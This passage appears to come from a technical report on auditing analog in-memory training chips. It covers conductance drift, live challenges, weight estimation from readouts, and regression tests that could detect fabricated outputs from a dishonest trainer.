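Checking the recorded values against a sister chip (another chip of the same design) is less precise than checking them against ordinary arithmetic, because the sister chip adds its own programming errors. Sister chips are more useful for measuring how much results vary between chips that are run honestly. The auditor should use several, since Büchel and colleagues note that noise differs between chips. Reloading the original tile also creates new programming errors, so the auditor gets the smallest difference only by repeating the computation before the tile is reprogrammed.

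Even if nobody changes the weights, conductance can drift. Le Gallo and colleagues describe this with a power law:

g(t) = g(t₀) · (t/t₀)^−ν

For example, if ν is 0.05, conductance is about 15 percent lower one day after programming than it is after one hour. A chip can correct most of a uniform decline by measuring a set of reference outputs after programming and again later. If their average size falls from s₀ to sₜ, the chip multiplies later results by s₀/sₜ. The trainer could log these measurements, and the auditor could use them to adjust repeated readings.

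A single factor can't correct every device, because ν varies between them. In simulations by Lammie and colleagues, the error started at about 14 percent and grew linearly with the logarithm of time. The auditor should therefore repeat measurements as soon as possible after the original reading.

A live challenge would avoid most of the delay. At the end of a segment, the trainer would pause and commit to the log, and the auditor would send unpredictable inputs while the weights were still in the array. The responses would show whether the tile's current weights were consistent with the declared ones. But the trainer could answer challenges from a second set of tiles holding the declared weights, so the auditor would also need to confirm which physical tile responded.

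### When the weights exist only in the array

Recomputing the products requires W, as does Freivalds' algorithm. If the only copy of W is in the analog array, the auditor has to use an estimate, and errors in that estimate widen the tolerance.

A recent readout can give a good estimate of the weights. Gokmen's regression method had a standard error of 0.002 per weight, which adds only about 0.2 LSB of error to a product in the 512-row example. But the estimate gets worse with every later pulse.

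Suppose the auditor can predict the average effect of a pulse, but each pulse randomly varies by 30 percent. In a device with 20 levels, one pulse then adds an uncertainty of about 0.03 to the weight. If every weight has received one pulse since the readout, this adds 3.5 LSB of uncertainty to each product. After 100 pulses per weight, it adds about 35 LSB, which is larger than a typical output, so the comparison becomes almost useless. With 1,200 levels, the same 100 pulses would add only about 0.6 LSB.

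Frequent readouts would limit these errors, but they aren't independent evidence, because they use the same converters and a dishonest trainer could invent the readout codes too. A live challenge or a signature from a trusted chip would make a readout more credible.

Even without knowing the weights, the auditor can test whether the codes could have come from some fixed matrix. If a tile has 512 inputs and processes no more than 512 independent input vectors, some matrix will fit any set of outputs perfectly. With 4,096 vectors, made-up outputs generally won't fit, so the auditor can estimate a matrix by regression and check whether the remaining errors look like noise. This works only if the weights stay nearly constant for the whole batch, which rules out designs that update the array after every example. The test also doesn't show whether the matrix is the one the trainer declared.
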